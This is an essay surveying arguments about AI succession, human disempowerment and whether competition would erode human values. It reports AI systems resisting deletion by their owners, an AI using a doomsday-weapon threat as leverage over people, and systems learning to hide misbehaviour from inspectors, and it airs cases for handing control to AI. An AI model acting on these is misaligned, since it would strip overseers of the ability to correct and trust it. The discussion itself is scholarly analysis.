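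The English aristocracy kept a good deal of its land after losing most of its political power in the early twentieth century, though taxes took part of it. The same laws protected all landowners, and nobody could easily write a rule that robbed only aristocrats. AI systems could easily tell humans from machines. If they could take human property without making one another's less secure, Hanson's main reason for expecting restraint would no longer apply.

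### Trading and taking

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent machines would simply take what people have. He is responding to the claim that the solar system is so large that such machines would leave Earth alone. If a machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap large enough to light the Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is 77 dollars, and he doesn't send strangers that sum merely because he can afford to. Humans couldn't buy the sunlight either, because the machine would sell it only if they could make something more valuable with it than the machine could.

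He applies the same reasoning to European settlers, who did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by driving them off their land. The historical record broadly supports this. In the Canadian fur trade, Europeans depended on Indigenous trappers, and for long periods the two sides mostly traded. But where Europeans wanted farmland, the people living on it were an obstacle.

His argument assumes that the machines don't care about people and can take what they want with almost no effort or loss. He says that keeping humanity alive would be easy for a machine that wanted to, since eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts. He also gives separate reasons for expecting very capable AI to keep seeking more energy. The argument about trade shows only that machines with no concern for humans would not spare them for profit. It applies less well to AI systems that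 might lose a fight or do great damage in winning it.

Salib and Goldstein, who teach law and philosophy, concentrate on AI systems of that kind. Under present law, a company owns its AI systems and may delete them whenever it likes, so a system with goals of its own has a reason to resist. The two authors describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack or leave the other alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
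|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. A promise not to attack would not help, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI system could then supply a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce an exchange of that size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. The threat of fines could also deter AI systems that own property from fraud or violence.

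Some evidence from human affairs supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But their numbers make peace look safer than it is. Salib and Goldstein don't account for the possibility that later gains may be worth less than immediate ones, and say that doing so would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. That is true only if the difference is tiny. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total gain from trading never exceeds 3,000, however long it lasts, and attacking yields more. So peace depends on how much people's future work is worth compared with the land, energy and computers that an attacker could seize now.

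In another of their examples, war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more. If the AI instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from a war and the humans 4 per cent. Both would still gain from peace, but humans might have to accept little more than 4 per cent. If the AI kept growing stronger, it could demand a new deal every year.

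Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme of rights for AI systems fails once those systems have no use for human work or can defeat humans without loss. The scheme also doesn't rule out a war that neither side wants, because even with contracts the best response to an expected attack is to attack first. The rights would also let AI systems build up the wealth that makes humans a minority among owners. Salib and Goldstein think the rights would still reduce the danger on balance, which seems plausible for AI systems that people can neither fully control nor easily defeat. For systems that companies can still switch off without a fight, the rights would mainly give away an advantage that humans now have.

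### Why states and companies pay attention to people

Contracts and property need a state to enforce them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* why a state would keep enforcing them for people it no longer needs. They argue that governments and companies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

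In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. If AI does the work, wages stop, and people have less to spend. Production could continue without their spending, because businesses would serve whoever had money. The owners of AI companies would still buy things, and the companies would buy chips and power from one another.

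States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Officials and police officers can refuse an order, and a ruler who loses the support of the army may lose power. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would be less constrained by its dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

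They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, as in Hanson's future. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Both could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path similar to absolute disempowerment, in which AI spreads and people lose their jobs and can no longer pay for basic needs. It draws on the same kind of scenario, so it adds little independent support.

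The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Governments now depend on citizens' taxes, but citizens would then depend on the government's payments, which would give it economic power over them. This is a good reason not to rely on payments alone, but it doesn't show that the payments would stop. The evidence from oil-rich countries, whose governments also rely less on taxing citizens, is divided. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth makes countries less democratic, but ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Rulers with oil still need human soldiers and police, so even the worst of these states are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues have in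 mind.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh points out that both assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because millions of people who were losing their incomes would still have votes for some time and could demand limits on AI or a share in its profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion before voters succeed, and point out that tobacco companies did this for decades. But governments eventually restricted tobacco, partly because its victims and their families could vote.

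Another reply is that people could have capable, aligned AI systems of their own, which would make it far easier to follow complicated laws, spot misleading campaigns and organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its user is not enough, because companies and countries would still have to compete by removing people from decisions. Personal AI systems would probably slow people's loss of influence considerably, but they would cost money to run, and a company or government with a million times a citizen's computing power could afford much better ones.

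People can protect themselves best while others still need their work. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one and saved much of the money in a public fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, whether or not they work. The governor cut the payment by about half in 2016, after the oil price had fallen, and state politicians have since decided its size each year.

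## Whether human values would survive competition

Suppose that payments like Alaska's dividend, which people can spend as they choose, lasted forever, and that humans stayed alive and comfortable beside far richer machines. The things humans care about could still become rare if those who spent their resources on friendship, music or play kept losing ground to those who spent everything on growth. So human survival would not guarantee that human values survive. Those values might also outlast the species if other beings came to hold them.

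### Who could hold human values

A value survives if someone still holds it and has the means to act on it. Love of music survives as long as somebody wants music and has time for it, but not if all that remains is a recording nobody wants to hear. "Human values" loosely means what people want for its own sake, such as love, humour, art, knowledge, play and happy children. People disagree about the list, and whether everything on it deserves to survive is a separate question.

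Ordinary humans, merged beings and AI systems could all hold human values. Humans already do, but they might end up with few resources. A merged being could remember music but lose interest in it if its human part did less and less of the thinking. An AI system could hold human values if its developers managed to instil them, and it could act on them after the last human had died. Someone who wants love and laughter to exist in the universe might find that tolerable, but someone who cares about particular people, or about humanity itself, would not.

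The spread of farming shows how a species can flourish while a way of life disappears. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. According to Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming, although early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Assadi calls this kind of outcome an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, since most people alive today exist only because of farming, as do symphonies and hospitals.

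### How growth could crowd out everything else

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could eliminate everything people care about while the economy kept growing. Bostrom argues that evolution's record of producing minds and language is poor evidence that it will go on producing good things, because observers can find themselves only on planets where evolution has gone well so far. If life died out early on 999 planets in every 1,000, the inhabitants of the remaining one would still look back on a long record of success.

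In one of Nick Bostrom's scenarios, people upload their minds and companies learn to sell separate mental abilities as modules. An upload who can hire an arithmetic module has no reason to keep up her own arithmetic. Later she hires one module to put her thoughts into words and another to make her decisions. Uploads who keep doing these things themselves pay more for the same result, and more efficient uploads gradually replace them. The economy could end up full of clever modules but with no conscious beings, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". He fears this outcome, though he doesn't object to minds that run on silicon.

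In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy, because the most competitive way to live turns out to be constant, repetitive work. He thinks people have leisure today partly because their tastes evolved in a different world and don't lead them to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, men would queue to donate to sperm banks. Incomes have also risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could soon outgrow any economy and leave each of them with barely enough to keep running.

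Some enjoyable activities might survive because they are useful as signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and people may partly tell jokes and write poems to show how clever they are. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of what people value. Most such displays in nature are for attracting mates, which a being that copies itself does not need. Banks already judge a customer's wealth from her statements rather than her watch, and future minds might let an auditor inspect them directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the feasts at which rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, destroyed their own wealth.

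The outsourcing scenario depends on facts that nobody knows. Bostrom concedes that modules may have to fit one another so closely that something like a human mind remains the most efficient unit. Companies could in principle outsource every task, but they do many themselves because finding suppliers, agreeing on terms and checking the work cost money. Software modules built to a common standard would need less of this work. It is also unclear whether consciousness is a separate process that a mind could drop to save resources, or an inherent part of certain kinds of thinking.

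### What one per cent a year costs

Suppose two lineages each own half of all resources. One reinvests everything it earns. The other spends part of its income on living by its values, and therefore grows one percentage point a year more slowly. With continuous growth, its share after *t* years is

1 / (1 + e^(0.01*t*))

This comes to 27 per cent after 100 years, 12 per cent after 200 and less than 1 per cent after 500. Only the gap between the growth rates matters, so the result is the same whether the rival grows by 3 per cent a year or 30.

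A faster economy could produce wider gaps. If resources doubled every month, as in Hanson's imagined economy of uploaded minds, and one lineage gave up a hundredth of its growth rate, its share would fall from half to 27 per cent in 12 years and to less than 1 per cent in 60.

The slower lineage doesn't necessarily become poor. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, it is about 22,000 times as rich after 500 years as it was at the start. Bostrom distinguishes between losers who run out of resources and die out, and losers who survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but own an ever smaller fraction of the world. He thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. How bad this seems depends on what a person wants. Someone who hopes her descendants will live well may be satisfied if they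 are a very rich minority, provided that the majority doesn't rob them, but someone who wants as many good lives as possible has lost nearly everything.

The calculation also assumes that the slower lineage spends a constant share of its wealth. If it instead spends a fixed sum each year, equal to 1 per cent of its starting wealth, and both lineages earn 3 per cent, the effect is the same as setting aside a third of the initial wealth as a permanent endowment and letting the rest grow. The lineage then always has at least two thirds as much as its rival, so its share of their combined wealth never falls below 40 per cent. Providing a good life for a fixed number of people is an expense of this kind, and it becomes trivial as wealth grows. But if people want more descendants, or each generation wants to live much better than the last, their spending rises with their wealth and the less favourable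 calculation applies.

### Moloch and the drift of values

The best-known name for this process is Moloch, from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they care about. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn’t Won*, counts fourteen examples in the essay. In one, rats live on an island with limited food, and only those that do nothing but compete and eat survive. In another, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each farm earns 1,000 dollars a month, but its waste costs every farm a dollar a month unless the farm pays 300 dollars a month to run a filter. With all the filters on, each farm earns 700 dollars. A farmer who switches his off earns 999 while the others earn 699, so everyone is tempted to do it, but if they all do, nobody earns anything.

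*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic and that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. In the fish-farm example, that isn't enough if it means each farmer values a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents. A farmer who switches off his filter gains 299 dollars and costs 999 neighbours a dollar each, which he would count as about 50 dollars. He would keep the filter on only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. Kinder farmers would also earn less and might sell to less kind ones. But the reply is right that people care about one another somewhat, and a little goodwill can make it easier to agree on a rule and punish those who break it.

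Robin Hanson goes further than Alexander in *On Evolved Values* (2021), which predicts that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will know that what they want is more descendants. Evolution gave humans a jumble of desires that led to children in ancient conditions but may fail to do so as conditions keep changing. A being that directly wants descendants can work out how to get them in new conditions. Hanson applies this to biological and artificial descendants alike. Unselfish tendencies, such as the willingness to build a bridge that everyone can use, will become rarer if acting on them leaves people with fewer successors than their rivals.

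Bostrom's paper uses the Hutterites, a Christian group who oppose birth control, as an example of how fast this could happen. A study published in 1953 found that they had an average of nine children per woman. If all the children survived and stayed, and the rest of the population only replaced itself, such a group would grow from 1 per cent to about half of the population in three generations. But Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so a trait that spreads quickly may not last. Hanson's prediction requires the desire for descendants to be both advantageous and reliably inherited, which is difficult for human culture to achieve but much easier for software that copies itself exactly.

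Values can also change without selection for having more descendants. *Value drift* is a change in what a society cares about that nobody chose, and it happens whenever children disagree with their parents or fashions change. Hanson now gives much of his attention to drift in human culture, which he blames for the worldwide fall in birth rates. He also uses drift to argue that AI is not a special threat. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he objects that common arguments for AI doom would apply to any descendants changed by training or selection. If those arguments were right, humans of the distant future would be no more valuable and no less dangerous than alien machines.

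This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that a small difference in values ruins everything, but it can also be a reason to worry more about human descendants rather than less about AI. The speed and size of the change matter too. Grandparents usually dislike some of what their grandchildren value, but the generations overlap, raise one another and share most of their concerns. An AI system that replaced people within a few years might share none of them. But as a commenter in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, drift would remain a problem even if AI systems were aligned, and AI would speed it up. Aligning the first generation would not settle the values of its successors 50 generations later.

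### Growing first and enjoying it later

People who want to act on their values don't have to do so immediately. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers whether humans could copy whatever an AI system with different goals would do to gain influence, and decide later how to use that influence. The name comes from an argument about games such as Hex, where an extra piece never hurts a player. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could place a piece anywhere and then use that strategy herself.

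Christiano supposes that an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and every group uses the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI. Humans should therefore expect to keep 99 per cent. In the example of the two lineages, a lineage that copied its rival for 500 years would still own half of all resources, about 75 times the share it would have if it gave up one percentage point of growth a year.

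Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption requires people who can wait, AI systems that gather resources for them as well as a rival's systems do, and resources that serve one purpose as easily as another. People's values must also stay the same until they use those resources. Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default that he hasn't proved, and most of his post is about how it could fail. He considers difficulty in aligning AI the most important failure. If developers can build extremely capable systems but can't make them work for people, the strategy of building one is available only to people who favor the goals those systems pursue.

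Other failures on Christiano's list come from human weaknesses. People care about the present, so they may consume their resources instead of investing them. Their values may drift, or persuasive AI systems may change them. People also need air, food and safety, so they are easier to threaten than software with backup copies. In the comments below the post, Christiano added that he particularly worries about people handing their resources to unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, a critic of the assumption, objected that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also carry out her mistaken instructions. If she tells it to start a car company, it may do so even when another business would give her far more influence. Christiano answered that the AI should follow a broader wish, such as to make her money and keep her in control of it. That is reasonable, but she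 would then have to trust the system to use methods she couldn't judge, which brings back the problem of alignment.

Threats are harder to copy than investments. Imagine that the AI with 1 per cent of resources has a weapon with a 10 per cent chance of giving it everything and a 90 per cent chance of destroying everyone, including itself. If it cares only about the amount it expects to control, using the weapon is worth ten times its current share. People can't make the same threat, because using the weapon would probably kill those they want to protect. They might have to give the AI a tenth of everything to keep the peace, and then face another demand. The symmetry argument assumes that whatever one side loses another gains, which is false of a war that could kill everyone.

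If members of a large group prefer to trade with one another, a smaller group gains less by doing the same. Strategy-stealing therefore protects human values best while the people who hold them, or AI systems that share them, own most of the world, and delay makes it less useful.

### Spreading through space

Assadi traces the argument for waiting to the researcher Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012 about a race through space. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as quickly as possible. Both send out probes that travel to a star, build more probes from the materials there and send them further.

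The Eudaimonians' probes need only an instruction to begin creating good lives once the expansion is over, so they don't have to carry any people. A probe already has to carry an AI system, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might add one part in a billion to its data and slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Neighbouring galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so the Locusts would gain almost nothing from their lead.

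A small handicap would matter in an endless race, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies out of reach. Digital instructions can also resist mutation, since a probe can compare several copies and correct the differences. Hanson accepted that the plan could work for a civilisation that competed as hard as its rivals at first, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. It is probably easier to program a probe to have these traits than to find a human government that has them.

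The result depends on the handicap being small. A civilisation whose probes were 1 per cent slower would fall 100 million light years behind over the same distance, and its rivals would reach nearly all the distant galaxies first. The Eudaimonians must also give up good lives wherever these would slow the expansion, and keep the stars they have captured when the Locusts run out of empty ones. Shulman's argument is strong against the claim that good values are too great a handicap in expanding through space. It is less reassuring about the generations who live during the race, or about values that people must practise to keep.

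### Ending the contest by agreement

Bostrom argues that people could change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. Markets would not do this by themselves. Stronger agents might steal from weaker ones, and people who paid for good things might come to value something else. Nearly everyone might also want joyful beings to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for them.

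A single country could not solve the problem with such a tax, because countries without one would grow faster. Alexander says much the same about authoritarian rule in one country, and hopes instead for a "Gardener", a power above all the competitors that would look after human values. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep control of evolution, because it would have no rivals to outgrow it. A singleton could even be a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It would not have to control everyday life, and it could allow all kinds of agents as long as none threatened to take over.

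Hanson doubts that even a world government would end selection. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that if a government decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval. A subsidy for joyful minds might therefore breed minds that are good at seeming joyful to officials, just as inspectors who punish AI systems for visible misbehaviour may breed systems that hide it. The only alternative Hanson sees is to stop evolution almost completely, which he rejects because he fears it would produce a civilisation that slowly rots. His objection shows that a world government would have to keep checking and correcting its rules, but not that every set of rules would fail. He concedes that there might be arrangements in which having many descendants also serves some other set of values, though they might be hard to maintain.

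People can sometimes limit competition without a central authority. Assadi describes a real version of Alexander's lake in Alanya, Turkey, where fishers were in danger of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers watched one another, and no outside power enforced the system. Countries have also agreed to restrict the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Both cases involved a single practice whose effects were fairly easy to see. An agreement to keep AI systems from competing too hard would have to cover much more activity, most of it inside computers.

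The parties would also need to trust the tools used to check compliance. Enemies might jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but a 2015 programming contest showed how one side could secretly rig them. Competitors had to write software for verifying nuclear warheads that looked honest to expert readers but helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead, and a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Better tools for verifying software would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

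Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. One can estimate the minimum probability of such a future by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails to appear, given that the earlier ones have failed. If those chances are 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the result is 21 per cent. To get below 1 per cent with equal chances at each step, one would have to think each safeguard had more than a 78 per cent chance of appearing even when the earlier ones had failed. Great confidence in avoiding an evolutionary future therefore looks unreasonable, though the calculation doesn't show that such a future is likely. The estimate also leaves out the chance that humans die out first, so Assadi adds a correction for that.

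The main risk of a world authority is that it could be oppressive and permanent. Bostrom acknowledges this, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, lists preventing autocracy after human-level AI among its priorities. People would also have nowhere to flee. Limited agreements about particular dangers look like a better first step for anyone who fears a bad authority more than losing some value to competition.

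### When expansion ends

The erosion of human values might stop without any agreement, because growth has physical limits. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, and by one rough estimate probes could eventually reach about a hundred billion billion stars. Going from today's energy use to that of all those stars takes only about 110 doublings. If two lineages start out equal and one gives up 1 per cent of its growth rate throughout, it ends with a little under half as much energy as its rival, or about 32 per cent of the total, however long the process takes. If it gives up 10 per cent, it ends with about 0.05 per cent of the total. So if growth then stops, a lineage that gave up a little growth for its values would keep a substantial share of the energy, but one that gave up much more would have almost none.

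The survivors would still have to defend what they had. If attack were easier than defence, lineages would compete over weapons instead of growth, and peaceful ones would again face pressure to spend less on what they valued. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them before ships improved. Distances between stars might protect people in a similar way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage before then.

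Secure owners could still change their minds, so some researchers have asked whether AI could fix a society's values permanently. Assadi gives several reasons to think it could. AI systems don't have to age or die, so they would not hand power to successors who disagree with them. They could keep exact records of what they were supposed to value and correct copying errors. If their goals drifted, people or other AI systems could restore an earlier version. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) concludes that *persistent path-dependence*, in which choices made in one period keep shaping the future indefinitely, is likely and may begin soon.

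The evidence from current systems is mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to some unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. If a little extra training can change a system's behaviour this much, its values are not yet stable. But the developers could go back to the original model, which no human society can do with its culture.

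AI could also narrow people's values without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, proposes that models learn from what people write, people adopt ideas from the models, and later models learn those ideas again. In records of conversations with GPT models, the researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. Other things changed at the same time, including who used the models and for what, so the records fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. Any narrowing would make it more likely that people locked in whichever values were popular when the technology arrived.

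Making human values permanent would let them survive competition, but it would also preserve their mistakes. If people in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, many societies would probably have kept slavery. Forethought therefore proposes commitments that expire and measures to slow the fastest phase of AI progress so that people have time to think. A Forethought newsletter essay, which makes a case for handing control to AI systems that pursue what is good, suggests a compromise. Current human values would govern the region of space around Earth, and AI systems would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. The AI systems would give up little, since the region near Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe. But the arrangement could last only if something stopped the much larger powers outside that region from breaking it.

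## Whether the winner would deserve to win

Handing distant galaxies to AI systems that pursue what is good makes sense only if someone can tell whether a system does pursue it. The argument attributed to Page seems to remove the need to examine the winner's values, because if the best always win, whoever ends up with the galaxies must be good.

### Fittest and best

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this kind of reasoning in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best" and "best" sounds like moral praise. In nature, what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae, and if it warmed, the Thames valley might suit only creatures from a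 tropical jungle. Neither change would make these organisms better than they are now.

Some of Huxley's contemporaries thought evolution could still guide morality, because it had produced people's moral feelings. Huxley agreed that it probably had, but said it had produced the immoral feelings too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", he said. He also thought goodness requires conduct, such as self-restraint and helping competitors, that is opposed to whatever brings success in the struggle for existence. This is an exaggeration, since groups often succeed by cooperating. But if kindness helps a group grow, that is not what makes it good, and it would still be good in a shrinking group.

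The critic Leslie Stephen replied a few months later in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, where he feared that human ethics would lose a fight against nature. He may have been right about who would win, but Huxley's point was that this does not settle who ought to win.

The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in 1739–40, when he complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Getting from "this system won" to "this system deserved to win" requires a further premise, such as that whatever wins is worthy. That premise absurdly implies that Germany's cause was good when it defeated France in June 1940 and bad when it lost the war in May 1945.

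Winning is sometimes evidence of merit. The winner of a marathon is probably the best runner, because the organisers designed the race to measure running and disqualify anyone who cheats. Customers' choices can show which products are good if the law punishes fraud. But an unregulated contest for resources measures only the ability to get and keep resources.

### A winner that feels nothing

Imagine a program that runs small online businesses and uses the profits to rent computers for more copies of itself. It has no experiences. If the number of copies doubles every month, one copy becomes more than a billion in 30 months. The copies outbid people for land and electricity until the last person dies, and then trade with one another for as long as the Sun shines.

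This program is extremely fit, and it may be more intelligent than any human. But nobody benefits from its success, not even the program, because nothing feels good or bad to it. If value depends on conscious beings, its victory has destroyed everything of value on Earth.

Not everyone thinks value depends on conscious experience. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought the beautiful world was better, but that unseen beauty was worth very little compared with somebody's enjoyment of it. He would therefore have found a world left to an unconscious program a great loss.

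A defender of Page's argument can answer that the actual winners would probably be conscious. They might be, but competition could also remove consciousness, as in Bostrom's scenario of an economy where minds outsource their mental functions.

### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

A victory for the most intelligent would not necessarily be good news, because greater intelligence may not bring the wisdom and kindness that many people expect. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A superintelligent system might therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

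For example, a programmer can make a strong chess engine try to lose by reversing how it scores the result. Getting checkmated by an opponent who is also trying to lose takes the same foresight as winning a normal game.

The thesis needs a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, excludes such cases, along with goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted. He then points out that anyone who says no highly intelligent system could have a certain goal must also believe that no kind of training or evolution could produce such a system. They must believe that a whole society working on one for a million years, with enormous resources, would fail, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone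 unless they succeeded and promised never to switch the system on. This is very hard to believe for an ordinary goal such as counting sand.

Armstrong also mentions that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humane Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because an AI might differ from most people much more than very clever people do.

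*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a superior reasoner might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them. Armstrong reports one version of this argument, which the computer scientist András Kornai drew from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that any agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its purposes, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it would contradict itself if it denied other agents the same right.

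The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. An AI could want its freedom, defend it by force, and never think that others had a duty to respect it. It could then take away their freedom without contradicting itself.

A better example for realists is Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, although it rests on no false belief. If goals can be irrational, good reasoning might correct them. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, an AI might lack whatever ability people need to grasp moral truths, or to care about them, and still predict and control the world just as well.

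This reply does not refute moral realism, but it is enough for a discussion of who wins, because power comes from planning. Realists can point out that people who argued about slavery eventually condemned it. But those people could already feel sympathy, and enslaved people resisted and spoke for themselves. An AI could know every moral truth without caring about any of them, just as an atheist can know every rule of a religion without following it.

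Even if moral truths motivated every AI that understood them, those AIs might lose to less scrupulous ones. So the realist's argument works only if all the serious competitors understand morality, or if those that do restrain the others.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show that the AI systems people actually build will have bad values, and training on human writing and human approval may well give them decent ones. Armstrong concludes only that developers can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals and have to work on the goals directly.

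### Machines as children

People who welcome AI successors rarely justify them by their victory alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the earliest, described in his 1988 book *Mind Children* a future in which humanity's artificial descendants had taken its place, and denied that this amounted to oblivion. Ten years later, he wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that such machines would be "ourselves in more potent form" and humanity's best hope for a long future. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected "tame" superintelligences to look after humans for a while in a comfortable retirement, but thought the future belonged to "wild" ones beyond human control.

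AI displacing humans would differ from children succeeding their parents, though the comparison is appealing because most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them. Parents die of old age or illness, not because their children need their resources. They also bring up their children and can be nearly certain that their children are conscious.

Moravec did not apply the comparison to children consistently either. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expected voters to have "few qualms" about denying rights to superior machines, because engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. Few people would accept treating children that way. He also wrote that whether humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new depended on one's point of view. If he is right, some of what people call merger could also be called succession.

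In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that making artificial beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This reason for creating such beings applies just as well if humans continue alongside them.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton set out a more recent case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable for four reasons:

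1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

The fourth step repeats Page's third claim, and the success of cattle, ants and bacteria is a reason to be cautious about it. The first step seems true today but is hardly certain to stay true, since countries have sometimes agreed to restrict a technology.

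Sutton claims that succession is inevitable, but he doesn't infer from this that it will be good, and he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. He gives other reasons to welcome it. One is that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also asked listeners to take the point of view of the universe, from which the appearance of designed minds is a transition comparable to the beginning of life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while people can understand and improve what they design. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that people should meet this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

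An event can be major in cosmic history without being good, as the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs shows. Sutton's contrast between copying and design also fits present AI badly, because developers understand little of what their systems have learned, a bit like parents with their children.

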